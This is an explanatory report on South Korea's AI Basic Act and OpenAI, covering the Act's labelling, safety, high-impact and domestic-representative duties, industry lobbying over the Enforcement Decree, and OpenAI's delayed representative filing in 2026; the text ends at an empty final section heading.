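# OpenAI and South Korea's AI Basic Act: Obligations, Lobbying and Compliance, 2024 to 2026

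## What the AI Basic Act requires of a foreign provider such as OpenAI

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national law that provides state support for the AI industry and imposes a fairly short list of duties on companies that supply AI. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties extend to foreign companies with Korean users, including OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT.

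*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces the law, which took about five years to pass, to a national AI strategy of December 2019. An earlier bill cleared a subcommittee in February 2023, but civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed it, and it lapsed when that Assembly's term ended. Members of the next Assembly introduced nineteen bills, which the science committee merged in November 2024. During this process, the term "high-risk AI" was changed to "high-impact AI". Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who sits on the presidential AI council, has campaigned for amendments and writes as a critic of the law, but the paper's description of the rules mostly matches what law firms tell their clients.

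The Act leaves thresholds, procedures and amounts to an Enforcement Decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which drafted the decree and enforces the Act, has also issued five guidelines on how it interprets both. The guidelines are not binding, as Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, but much of the practical detail appears only in them. The Assembly has also amended the Act since passing it. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists the main decree changes for July 2026. They concern procurement, start-up funding and help for people with poor access to AI, and none of them affects the duties described here.

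### Whom the Act reaches

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a column on foreign companies' representatives, that a company with no server or office in the country still falls under the Act once it offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users. National-security AI is exempt, according to a note by the American law firm Cooley.

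The duties fall on two kinds of "AI business operators": developers, which make and provide AI, and AI-using operators, which provide products or services that run on a developer's AI. A company can be both. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT as an example of the developer category and Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company that sells a writing service built on AI models, as an example of an AI-using operator.

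A user is whoever receives the AI product or service, and users have no duties under the Act. Someone who makes YouTube videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a user. On MSIT's reading, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and runs it on patients is also a user. The Korean Act, as MSIT applies it, mostly protects the businesses that deploy AI, while the EU's AI Act puts duties on those businesses and protects the people their systems affect. Park thinks MSIT misreads the statute and that the term "AI-using operator" more naturally means deployers, a reading a court would be free to adopt.

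### Notice and labels

Article 31 is the provision that affects ChatGPT's ordinary business. Its first paragraph requires an operator to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. The decree accepts a statement in the terms of use, in a manual, on packaging or on the screen. Park is unsure that such a general disclosure meets the statute's requirement of prior notice. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), operators are exempt from all or part of the duty where the use of AI is plain from the product's name or on-screen text, or where they use AI only for their own internal business.

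The second paragraph requires an operator that provides generative AI, or a service using it, to indicate that AI produced the output. The decree lets the operator use either a mark that people can see or hear or one that only machines can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. If the operator uses a machine-readable mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI produced the output.

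The third paragraph removes that choice for sound, images and video that people would struggle to tell from the real thing, and requires a mark that users clearly recognise. If the output is an artistic or creative work, the operator must still label it but may place the mark where it does not spoil the work. The second and third paragraphs overlap, which Park attributes to a drafting error.

MSIT's transparency guideline tries to make all this workable by separating output that stays inside a service from output that leaves it. Inside a chat service, an opening notice or a logo that stays in the chat window is enough. Once a user downloads or shares the output, the label has to travel with it:

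| Exported output | Ways to label it |
|---|---|
| Text file | Document header or file metadata |
| Code | Project description or comments in the code |
| Image | Visible logo, or watermark or metadata with a notice at download |
| Realistic ("deepfake") image | A mark people can perceive |
| Video | Logo or opening notice, or an invisible mark with a notice at download |
| Realistic ("deepfake") video | A mark people can perceive, normally for the whole playback |
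| Audio | Statement at the start, or an invisible mark with a notice at download |

Park reports that MSIT's guideline includes OpenAI's visible Sora logo, embedded in the picture, as an example of a valid human-readable mark, alongside Google's Gemini logo. OpenAI can therefore see what form of label MSIT will accept, but the example doesn't establish that OpenAI labels every file that needs it.

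### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 covers what Korean sources call high-performance or "most advanced" AI, and it leaves the threshold to the decree. The figure people quote is 10^26 floating-point operations, the total arithmetic used to train the system. To qualify under Article 24 of the decree, a system must also use state-of-the-art AI technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Park treats these as further thresholds on top of the compute figure, as do Shin & Kim and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley gives only the compute figure, but it was working from the ministry's earlier legislative notice.

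In principle, then, a company could exceed 10^26 operations and still argue that its system is no longer state of the art, or that its risks are narrow. Neither argument looks promising for an OpenAI flagship. Park cites March 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Park calls such figures speculative and adds that no Korean model had reached the threshold. If Article 32 applied to any companies at that point, it applied only to American ones.

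An operator above the threshold, including a foreign one, must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's whole life cycle, and must set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to MSIT. This takes far more work than displaying a logo in a chat window. It is hard to judge from the statute how much documentation is required, and Park finds the accompanying guideline broad and ambiguous.

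### High-impact AI

Whether AI is "high-impact" depends on the field it is used in and how much harm it could do there. Article 2, in CSET's English text, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists fields including energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, public-sector decisions about citizens and the assessment of schoolchildren. It also lists judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessment. The decree can add other fields.

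Article 33 makes the operator do the sorting. Before it provides AI, or a product that uses AI, it must review whether the thing is high-impact, and if in doubt it may ask MSIT to confirm. A positive answer brings in Article 34. The operator then needs:

- a risk management plan
- a plan for explaining results, including the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as the technology allows
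- a user protection plan
- human oversight of the system
- documents showing that it did these things, which it keeps for five years

The operator must also post the main points on its website or premises, excluding trade secrets. Under Article 35, it need only "endeavor" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and it faces no sanction for skipping the assessment.

MSIT's guideline narrowed several of the listed fields, including hiring, to fully automated uses, and the ministry has said that little apart from highly autonomous self-driving cars currently qualifies as high-impact AI. Lawyers still find the category's boundaries unclear. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported on a Seoul seminar in November 2026 at which the lawyer Kang Ji-won asked how far the category extends beyond hiring into other personnel decisions. Kang also asked what happens when an AI scores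 an applicant and an employee merely consults the score. Such cases require judging how much the score influenced the outcome, and the criteria for that are vague.

### The domestic representative

Article 36 addresses a practical difficulty: MSIT cannot easily question a company that is not in Korea. An AI business operator with no address or place of business in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four tests in Article 29 of the decree:

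- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
- it had a daily average of at least one million users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- MSIT has fined it for defying a suspension or corrective order under the Act.

The operator converts its revenue into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, and 이 warns that a currency swing alone can therefore push a company over the threshold. In the published summaries, neither revenue figure is limited to sales made in Korea. OpenAI has had a Seoul office since September 2025, and if that office counts as the operator's own place of business, the opening condition of Article 36 may mean that the article does not bind the company at all.

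The representative can be a person or a company, but must have an address or place of business in Korea. The representative does not have to be a Korean national, but MSIT's help desk expects someone who can communicate smoothly in Korean. The operator reports the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address to MSIT by official letter, publishes the same details online, and corrects the report without delay if the representative changes.

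The representative has three tasks: submitting the results of the Article 32 safety measures, asking MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact under Article 33, and helping the operator carry out the Article 34 measures, which includes checking that the documents are current and accurate. The representative has no assigned role in the notices and labels that ChatGPT's users see. If the representative breaks the law while doing any of the three tasks, the breach counts as the operator's own under Article 36.

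### Fines and the grace period

Article 43 caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A company can be fined for not giving users advance notice, not appointing a required representative, defying an MSIT order, or refusing an inspection. If a label is missing, MSIT first issues a corrective order, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that order. The same sequence applies to breaches of the high-impact duties.

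The decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a representative at 20 million won, whether the violation is the first, second or third. 이 considers this strict, since most Korean fine schedules start low and rise with repeat violations. The fine is still small for the companies it covers, as one that only just meets the 1-trillion-won test earns 50,000 times that amount in a year. For a company of OpenAI's size, the more serious sanction is MSIT's power to order the suspension of a service that threatens safety.

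MSIT has announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it is deferring fines and the fact-finding investigations that would lead to them. According to Shin & Kim, corrective orders are also deferred. The ministry reserves the right to investigate in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations, and Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds "national damage" to the exceptions. The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so an operator that fails to give the required notice is already breaking the law, even though it will probably not be fined. The grace period could end as early as January 2027.

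### ChatGPT, a generated image and a hiring tool

OpenAI developed the model behind ChatGPT and also provides the service, so on MSIT's reading it is both kinds of operator, and a person in Busan who asks ChatGPT a question is the user. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported that MSIT places the transparency duties on whoever offers the service directly to users, including overseas providers. OpenAI must therefore provide both the notice and the label. A line in the terms or on the screen is enough for the notice, unless the name "ChatGPT" and the text around it already make one unnecessary, and a logo in the chat window is enough for the label. It is less clear how the rules treat text that the user copies out of the window, because it has left the service but the guideline's methods for exported text assume a file.

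OpenAI must also take the Article 32 measures if the model meets all three conditions, and it must carry out the Article 33 review whatever the model's size. It is not obvious whether a general-purpose chatbot should count as high-impact in that review. People can use ChatGPT for recipe suggestions, but also to mark a pupil's essay, and school assessment is on the high-impact list.

When a user asks ChatGPT for a picture, the interface can carry the label while the picture stays in the conversation. If the user downloads it, OpenAI must mark the file itself, and metadata is enough only if ChatGPT also notifies the user about it at the time. If the picture could pass for a photograph, metadata is not enough and the file needs a mark that people can perceive. OpenAI produces the file, so it has to judge first whether the picture could pass for a photograph. Retouched photographs raise a further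 problem, because companies are unsure what counts as AI output when the AI only edits or converts something (정, 2026, *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper from the Korean start-up group Startup Alliance). The user may post the downloaded picture anywhere, and Shin & Kim observe that there is currently no legal basis for penalising someone who crops out the logo that marks it.

The hiring tool is the difficult case. Suppose a Korean firm builds it on OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, and sells it to an employer to screen applicants. The Korean firm is an AI-using operator, so it must give the employer advance notice and label any assessment the model writes. It must also review whether the tool is high-impact. If the tool rejects applicants without human involvement, it very likely is, and the Article 34 duties apply. If a recruiter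 makes the final decision, MSIT's guideline suggests the tool is not high-impact, subject to Kang's doubts about how much the tool's score influences that decision. The employer is only a user. Article 31 gives the applicant, the person most affected, no right to be told that an AI was involved.

If the employer builds the tool for its own recruiters and doesn't sell it, there may not even be a Korean operator for the Act to regulate. Kang gave the similar example of a bank that screens loans with AI it developed itself. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans and does not "provide" AI, so it owes no notice. Kang did not endorse that argument and wants the law clarified to rule it out.

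OpenAI's own position in the hiring case is the least settled. Under MSIT's approach, the Korean firm is responsible for notices and labels because it deals with the employer, although Article 31 literally covers anyone who "provides" generative AI, which OpenAI does through the API. Under Article 34, the guideline makes developers responsible for explainability and the overview of training data, and says they should give information and training to the companies that build on their systems. This makes much more sense for a developer of hiring software than for the maker of a general-purpose model, whose customer may use it for hiring without telling anyone. Park finds that the guidelines do not settle whether general-purpose models are exempt. The presidential AI council has asked MSIT to exclude them explicitly from the high-impact category. MSIT has set up a task force to amend the Act,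 but Park is uncertain how many of the council's requests the bill will include.

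## How OpenAI and its industry approached the rules before they took effect, December 2024 to January 2026

The AI Basic Act left so much to the Enforcement Decree that companies had most of 2025 to argue about what it would mean for them. The US International Trade Administration (2025) told American firms to expect MSIT's rules in the first half of that year and asked them for comments, but the first draft did not appear until September. Meanwhile, OpenAI courted both main political parties and then the new government, mostly over infrastructure and investment. Trade associations made the detailed arguments about the decree.

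### Meetings around the 2025 election

On 26 May 2025, about a week before South Korea's presidential election, OpenAI's Chief Strategy Officer, Jason Kwon, announced at a press conference in Seoul that OpenAI had set up a Korean legal entity and would open an office. Korea already had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, and ChatGPT held about 72% of the Korean market for generative AI apps, according to Korea Economic Daily's *OpenAI Officially Enters South Korea... Establishes Third Asian Branch*.

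OpenAI also held closed-door meetings that day. Korea Economic Daily reported that these were with the presidential camps of the Democratic Party and the People Power Party, "and others". *OpenAI to open office in Seoul* (Jeong, 2025) described the people Kwon met as the two parties' AI policy officials and the subject as national AI infrastructure. AI Matters, a Korean news site, reported that the Democratic Party meeting included Lim Moon-young, who chaired the party's Digital Special Committee, and Chae Bo-gun, its strategic planning director. Kwon brought OpenAI's Asia-Pacific policy director, Sandy Koonvatanagarn, and its head of international business, Oliver Jay. All three accounts identify the people OpenAI met by party role, and none establishes that a sitting member of the National Assembly took part.

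Korea Economic Daily added that OpenAI was willing to be involved in AI policy, including the AI Basic Act. Kwon's quoted comment was vaguer, saying that OpenAI was "ready to collaborate" if there was a way to develop AI safely in Korea. The newspaper made the link to the Act itself, and it did not report any request about the decree's contents.

The Democratic Party's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won. Kwon congratulated Lee on X on 4 June and promised to support his AI policies, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI CSO promises support for Lee's AI initiatives* (2025) reported. In the same post, which AI Matters' *OpenAI CSO Congratulates President-Elect Lee Jae-myung* translated, Kwon mentioned having met Lee's team in Korea the week before, so the May meetings had already introduced OpenAI to members of the incoming government.

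### The first draft and the Seoul office

MSIT reported its first draft to the presidential AI strategy committee on 8 September, promising "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before any fines (Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). OpenAI opened its Seoul office two days later. At the opening, Kwon played down concerns about the decree's delay (Yoo, 2025, *OpenAI opens South Korea office, sees more partnerships despite sovereign AI drive*). Kwon described OpenAI as a partner to the government in seeking the best long-term outcome for users. OpenAI evidently didn't want a public quarrel over the timetable, but Kwon's remarks don't show what it thought of the draft, which was only two days old.

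On 17 September MSIT briefed reporters on the draft decree and its accompanying draft notices and guidelines. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that both companies would come under the domestic representative rule, which would count revenue at headquarters level. The article does not attribute the two names to an official, so the reporter, rather than MSIT, may have applied the revenue test to OpenAI. It also does not address whether OpenAI's week-old Seoul office might exempt the company from the rule. The newspaper wrote that no model yet reached the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, was well above it.

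In a keynote at the Global Privacy Assembly that same day, Kwon did ask for a change in the law on a different subject. Kwon called for "AI privilege", meaning legal confidentiality for people's conversations with AI, like that between patients and doctors (Asia Business Daily's *Jason Kwon, OpenAI CSO, Delivers Keynote at GPA on the 17th*).

MSIT revised the draft and opened a 40-day formal notice period on 12 November. The period ended on 22 December, one month before the Act took effect. The minister, Bae Kyunghoon, promised to reflect "various voices from the field", Asia Business Daily reported.

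### The ministry memorandum and the economic blueprint

OpenAI grew much closer to the government on 1 October, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the leaders of Samsung and SK met President Lee. Both groups joined Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres, and planned to expand memory-chip production for it. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with MSIT to explore AI data centres outside the Seoul region, which suited the government's policy of spreading growth across the country.

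MSIT was thus pursuing an investment from OpenAI while deciding what rules the company would have to follow. That is a reason to look closely at how the decree changed, but OpenAI's published description of the memorandum does not mention the Act, and there is no evidence that either side linked the investment to the rules.

On 23 October 2025, OpenAI published *AI in South Korea*, a 27-page "economic blueprint". Most of it argues that Korea should build its own AI models and also adopt those of leading foreign developers, including OpenAI. *AI in South Korea* mentions the Act briefly and politely. It calls the law a framework for raising competitiveness "while ensuring public trust", and says the "clarity and relevance" of the coming guidelines will determine how well they foster the industry while limiting risks.

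OpenAI criticises Korean policy more sharply in a passage headed "Inconsistent policy guidelines", which does not name the Act. It calls Korean rules, particularly on data protection, a "patchwork" that creates compliance burdens and undermines legal clarity. It complains that policies shift with government priorities and that "even enacted laws struggle to deliver meaningful progress". To address uncertainty about advanced AI, it recommends adopting clear definitions that match those used abroad and giving firms expert guidance and training in using frontier AI. Elsewhere it argues for removing unnecessary barriers to innovation and cites the Trump administration's deregulatory AI plan as an example.

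The general direction is clear, but OpenAI takes no position in the blueprint on labels, the compute threshold, the high-impact duties or the domestic representative. MSIT had published drafts on all four more than a month earlier.

The blueprint contains no comment on the decree in OpenAI's own name, and the trade associations' filings do not mention one. OpenAI may still have sent one to a ministry without publishing it.

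### Two trade associations

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents more than forty software companies. It sent MSIT its first comments on 21 March 2025, before there was a draft, and filed again in October and December (BSA, 2025). A footnote in each filing lists OpenAI as a member, but membership does not show that OpenAI wrote, requested or agreed with any particular point. Other members include Workday and Salesforce, which sell business software that uses AI, and their interests can differ from those of a company that sells the underlying models.

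The second association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), published article-by-article comments in October. The comments don't include a member list, so they don't show whether OpenAI was a member at the time. The positions below are the associations' own.

### Developers and the companies that build on them

Both associations wanted MSIT to divide the duties between companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it in products. BSA argued in March that a developer knows its training data and the system's limits, while a deployer knows the system's purpose and sees its effect on customers. The September guidelines partly did this by placing the transparency duty on whichever business provides the final product to users. BSA called this very important progress in its comments of 2 October, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025), because a model's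 developer would not have to give notice for products that other companies built on the model.

CCIA wanted the decree itself to limit the notice duty to deployers. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own model, CCIA's wording might have let OpenAI argue that it was only a developer and owed ChatGPT's users no notice. CCIA probably did not intend this, since its stated concern was developers who cannot see how others present their models.

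The associations BSA and CCIA disagreed about a clause in draft Article 26. The clause would treat a deployer as having met the high-impact duties if the developer had already carried out the main measures and the deployer had not significantly changed how the system worked. BSA asked MSIT to delete it, saying that deployers routinely fine-tune the systems they buy and that nobody could tell whether this was a significant change. BSA also thought some duties, such as human oversight, only make sense for the company that knows the setting where the system is used. CCIA kept the clause in its proposed redraft.

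The draft guidelines would help OpenAI by treating a company that built a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system as a high-impact developer. CCIA wanted this rule in the decree, so that the original developer would not be responsible for uses it had neither intended nor controlled. Under the rule, the Korean firm that made the hiring tool on OpenAI's API would bear the developer's high-impact duties.

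### Labels

BSA asked MSIT in March not to require visible watermarks, which it considered easy to remove and a nuisance to viewers. It preferred C2PA, an open technical standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and edits. The September draft was close to this request. Operators could choose between a label readable by people and one readable by machines, and the guidelines accepted invisible C2PA metadata.

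In November MSIT added a requirement that any machine-readable label be accompanied by at least one notice to the user. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025), filed on the last day of the notice period, asked for the September wording back. It argued that the notice was redundant, contradicted the guidelines and would tire users with warnings. This seems overstated for a chatbot, which can show one line on the screen. BSA had a better point about services that generate content continuously, where it is unclear when the operator should give the single notice.

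BSA also wanted an exemption for minor edits such as cropping or adjusting brightness, similar to one in the EU's AI Act. It gave the example of a photographer who uses AI to blur car number plates.

BSA's December proposal for deepfakes went much further, asking that the duty to mark realistic images, sound and video apply only when someone makes them public, and that it fall on whoever publishes them. BSA reasoned that the publisher knows the context and the toolmaker usually doesn't. But ordinary users have no duties under the Act, so if one made a convincing fake in ChatGPT and posted it, the proposal would have relieved OpenAI of the duty without clearly giving it to anyone else.

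CCIA's main complaint was duplication. It asked MSIT to let a single clear mark satisfy both the general labelling rule and the deepfake rule, and to accept compliance with equivalent foreign laws. The November draft partly met the first request by exempting operators from the general rule where they had already clearly marked a realistic output.

### The compute threshold

In March, BSA had asked for a suitably high compute threshold and criticised the EU's figure of 10^25 operations as too low. MSIT's draft set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. By October, BSA wanted the ministry to move away from compute altogether, arguing that training compute does not track risk and that the number would soon be out of date.

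*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a fuller case against the threshold. It argues that the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't measure what happens when people use it. It adds that a threshold that catches large language models may miss powerful vision models, and that fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's impact with little extra compute. ITIF wants Korea AISI, the country's public AI safety institute, to test released models in high-impact fields and track their failures.

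CCIA also objected on trade grounds that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with much less compute, would avoid the duties that American models of comparable ability had to meet. It suggested that this could conflict with Korea's commitments under WTO rules and its trade agreement with the United States. But it conceded that the safety duties were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily.

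These are good objections to using compute as the only test of risk, but they are weaker against the Korean rule, where compute is one of three conditions. ITIF's alternative also begins only after a model's release. A developer knows its training compute before then, so a ministry that wants a risk assessment by release can at least apply the compute test in time.

Both associations asked MSIT to apply the threshold to models rather than the systems built from them. One language model may be used in hundreds of products, and CCIA feared that each would need a separate risk assessment. The change would spare OpenAI repeated paperwork while leaving it clearly responsible for the model. BSA also objected to the draft guidelines' reporting schedule, which would require companies to submit results every year and within a month of noticing a new risk. It wanted companies to keep the documents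 and submit them only if MSIT was investigating actual harm.

### High-impact AI and impact assessment

In its March filing, BSA asked MSIT to define high-impact AI by what a system decides, not by the industry that uses it. A hospital's spam filter, for example, is used in health care but makes no medical decisions. BSA wanted the category to centre on systems that determine people's access to things like housing, jobs and credit, and asked MSIT to state that general-purpose models are not high-impact by default.

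CCIA proposed covering only systems that a provider intends for a listed use. It also worried about how long companies would wait to learn whether their systems were high-impact. Under the draft, MSIT would have 30 days to answer and could take another 30, and a request for reconsideration could add 30 more. CCIA suggested that MSIT answer quickly for plainly harmless systems, and that a company not be held liable if it launched on a reasonable judgment while it waited.

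CCIA wanted deployers to take primary responsibility for impact assessments, with developers making reasonable efforts to supply technical information. It also wanted MSIT to accept equivalent assessments done under international standards. BSA asked more narrowly that the factors for judging "significant impact" under the safety rules match those in the impact assessment. The dispute over impact assessments mattered less than the others because the assessment is not compulsory.

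### The representative rule and the start date

BSA first proposed that the domestic representative rule should cover only foreign companies that deploy high-impact AI and have substantial operations in Korea. If MSIT had agreed, OpenAI would have had a good argument that ChatGPT did not trigger the rule. By October BSA had scaled back its request, asking that the revenue tests count only revenue from Korean users and that the representative serve only as a contact point. ITIF opposed the revenue and user thresholds entirely, arguing that a risky use of AI should get the same oversight whether the provider is Korean or foreign.

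The associations also wanted more time. CCIA asked for an enforcement moratorium of at least six months, preferably a year. BSA argued in December that a grace period for fines was not enough, because MSIT could still demand documents, inspect offices and issue corrective orders. It called for suspending Articles 31 to 36 themselves, which would have required the National Assembly to act, since a ministry cannot postpone a statute by decree.

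Rights groups thought the draft was already far too weak. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported on 14 November that critics called AI "effectively unregulated" under the draft and objected to its neglect of human rights risks. The privacy lawyer Min had reached a similar view of the September draft in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, judging the law's regulatory side "largely symbolic". This criticism is compatible with companies' complaints about unclear duties, since working out those duties can be costly even if the ministry is unlikely to punish violations. Meanwhile, a job applicant can be left without protection even when the company that made the hiring tool completes the required paperwork.

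### What changed by January 2026

| Request | Drafts of 2025 | Rules in force from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the duties or their enforcement | No fines in the grace period, but investigations and corrective orders possible | Duties apply, but MSIT defers fines, investigations and corrective orders except in serious cases |
| Accept machine-readable labels without a further notice | Yes in September, no in November | No |
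| Drop the compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Put the two other safety criteria in the decree | In a ministry notice | In Article 24 of the decree |
| Count only Korean revenue in the representative rule | Headquarters revenue | No such limit in published summaries |
| Keep general-purpose models out of the high-impact category | No explicit exclusion | Still unsettled |

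The industry gained most on enforcement. MSIT had told reporters in September that it could investigate companies and order corrections during the grace period, and it later deferred both. CCIA got roughly the moratorium it wanted. BSA did not get the duties suspended, but it was spared most of the consequences it had warned about. This was a setback for the rights groups, which already thought the penalties came too late.

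CCIA had also asked MSIT to move the two further safety criteria from lower-level documents into the decree, which now includes them. This gives OpenAI a stronger legal basis if it wants to argue that a model above the threshold falls outside Article 32. The representative rule changed only slightly. According to ITIF, the draft would have covered a company that received a corrective order after a serious safety incident, whereas the final version requires that MSIT has fined the company for defying an order.

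This does not prove that the associations caused the changes, because MSIT was also hearing from Korean companies, civic groups and other ministries. The argument continued after the Act took effect. In August 2026, BSA (2026) urged MSIT to hold back a new notice on the Article 32 safety duties while the government was still reviewing the Act.

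## The domestic representative OpenAI had not reported, January to December 2026

By 7 August 2026, the date of the latest published account, OpenAI had not finished reporting a domestic representative to MSIT under the AI Basic Act. Once the Act took effect, this was the easiest of OpenAI's duties for outsiders to check, because it depends only on whether a company has reported a representative. OpenAI had named a domestic representative under South Korea's privacy law in spring 2026, a separate appointment that is easy to confuse with this one.

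### The representative OpenAI did appoint

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's privacy regulator, enforces the older of the two rules. The rule requires large foreign companies that handle Koreans' personal data to have a representative in the country. According to the English text in Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*, the representative does the work of a privacy officer, handles notices about personal data and submits documents to the regulator.

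An amendment that took effect on 2 October 2025 required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its domestic representative and supervise its work. A week earlier, PIPC had announced that sixteen companies with Korean subsidiaries were using law firms or other entities as their representatives instead, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives*. The sixteen included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had already appointed their subsidiaries.

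The companies had until 2 April 2026 to make the change. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April, adding a separate link to provisions for Korean users, and a PIPC official later confirmed the appointment to Son, a reporter at Digital Today. Under this law, a company names its representative in its privacy policy and PIPC checks, so the company does not have to file anything.

The AI Basic Act also requires the operator to report its representative to MSIT. OpenAI could presumably give both jobs to its Korean subsidiary, but the notice in its privacy policy would not meet this requirement.

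### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

In May 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign AI company that had reported a representative to MSIT. Son found that Anthropic had appointed its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, named a legal executive from its headquarters as the person responsible, and published the contact details. OpenAI said it would also follow the AI Basic Act's rule, but Son's report gives no date. An MSIT official told Son that the rule applied to OpenAI and that the ministry was recommending that companies appoint representatives before the grace period ended.

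By 7 August, Anthropic was still the only company to have both appointed a domestic representative and reported the appointment, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its application at MSIT's request. OpenAI and others had not completed the process, and the article does not make clear whether OpenAI had started the paperwork.

MSIT planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late, explain the rule and press them to file. No public evidence indicates that the meeting had taken place by early December, or that OpenAI had filed. OpenAI could have filed since August without press coverage, though the Act would then require it to publish the representative's details online.

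Foreign game companies have done better. 곽 (2026), in *해외 게임사 국내대리인 제도 '구멍'*, reported from a National Assembly audit in October that all 81 foreign companies required to appoint a representative in 2026 under Korea's game law had done so. That figure somewhat overstates the rule's success, because its criteria leave out most of the foreign companies that the games regulator has trouble with. Of the 277 that had received correction requests over three years, only 40 were required to appoint a representative. Still, the figure suggests that foreign companies can manage this sort of appointment.

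### Whether a company with a Seoul office needs a representative

Article 36 covers only operators with no address or place of business in Korea, so on a quick reading it does not apply to OpenAI, which has a Korean company and a Seoul office. Some guides for foreign businesses encouraged that reading. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) described the duty as falling on foreign firms without a physical office in Korea. The International Trade Administration called the rule particularly relevant to American companies serving Korean users from abroad "without a local entity". The introduction to CSET's translation instead describes a requirement on foreign AI companies "operating in the country", which would include OpenAI.

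In August, an MSIT official told ZDNet Korea that who actually runs the service matters more than whether the company has a Korean corporation. If the overseas headquarters runs it, the company needs a domestic representative even when it has a Korean subsidiary. The official said the rule was meant to connect the headquarters with the government.

The article does not mention who runs the service, but applying it requires the operator's address, so one must first identify the operator. If OpenAI's American company provides ChatGPT and its Korean company only sells and supports it, then the American company is the operator, and the Korean company's office is not the operator's. This reading stays fairly close to the text, because a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent.

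The privacy law is good evidence that a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary can still count as having "no address or place of business" in Korea. Its rule on domestic representatives opens with that same condition, then tells foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary, which would be pointless if having one already exempted them. The telecoms law has a similar clause. In CYRILLA's English text of the *Telecommunications Business Act*, a foreign operator that has established a Korean corporation, or has dominant influence over one, must choose that corporation as its representative.

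The AI Basic Act has no such clause. The National Assembly probably left the choice of representative open, so that a company may appoint a subsidiary, a law firm or an individual. OpenAI could argue instead that the Assembly omitted the clause because it did not mean to cover companies with subsidiaries.

MSIT's test fits the text less well if the foreign company opens a branch in Korea rather than a separate subsidiary. The ministry would still want a representative because the headquarters would run the service, but the operator would now have a place of business in the country. The lawyer 이 (Lee Soo-kyung in Inven Global's English report) takes a view close to MSIT's. Inven Global's *The AI Basic Act is in Effect* reports from a law firm seminar that neither a subsidiary nor a liaison office automatically exempts a company. Lee thinks a separate representative might be unnecessary if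 the Korean entity really handles the business and makes the decisions. If it only does marketing or support, the company probably needs one.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would set up infrastructure in Korea for inference, the computation that produces a model's answers, and was in talks with several Korean operators to secure the chips (Shin, 2026, *Enterprise ChatGPT Use Surges 28-Fold in a Year*). Running its own site would strengthen OpenAI's claim to a place of business in Korea much more than renting capacity from a Korean provider would. Neither would matter under MSIT's test as long as OpenAI's headquarters ran the service.

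On the text alone, MSIT has the better argument for OpenAI's present arrangement, provided that the Seoul office belongs to the subsidiary and the subsidiary does not run ChatGPT. But an official's remark to a reporter does not bind a court, and the decree could have been clearer on this point. OpenAI has not publicly claimed to be exempt, and its statement in May that it would comply suggests that it does not consider itself exempt. Anthropic reported a representative although it also has a Korean company.

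### Reasons for the delay

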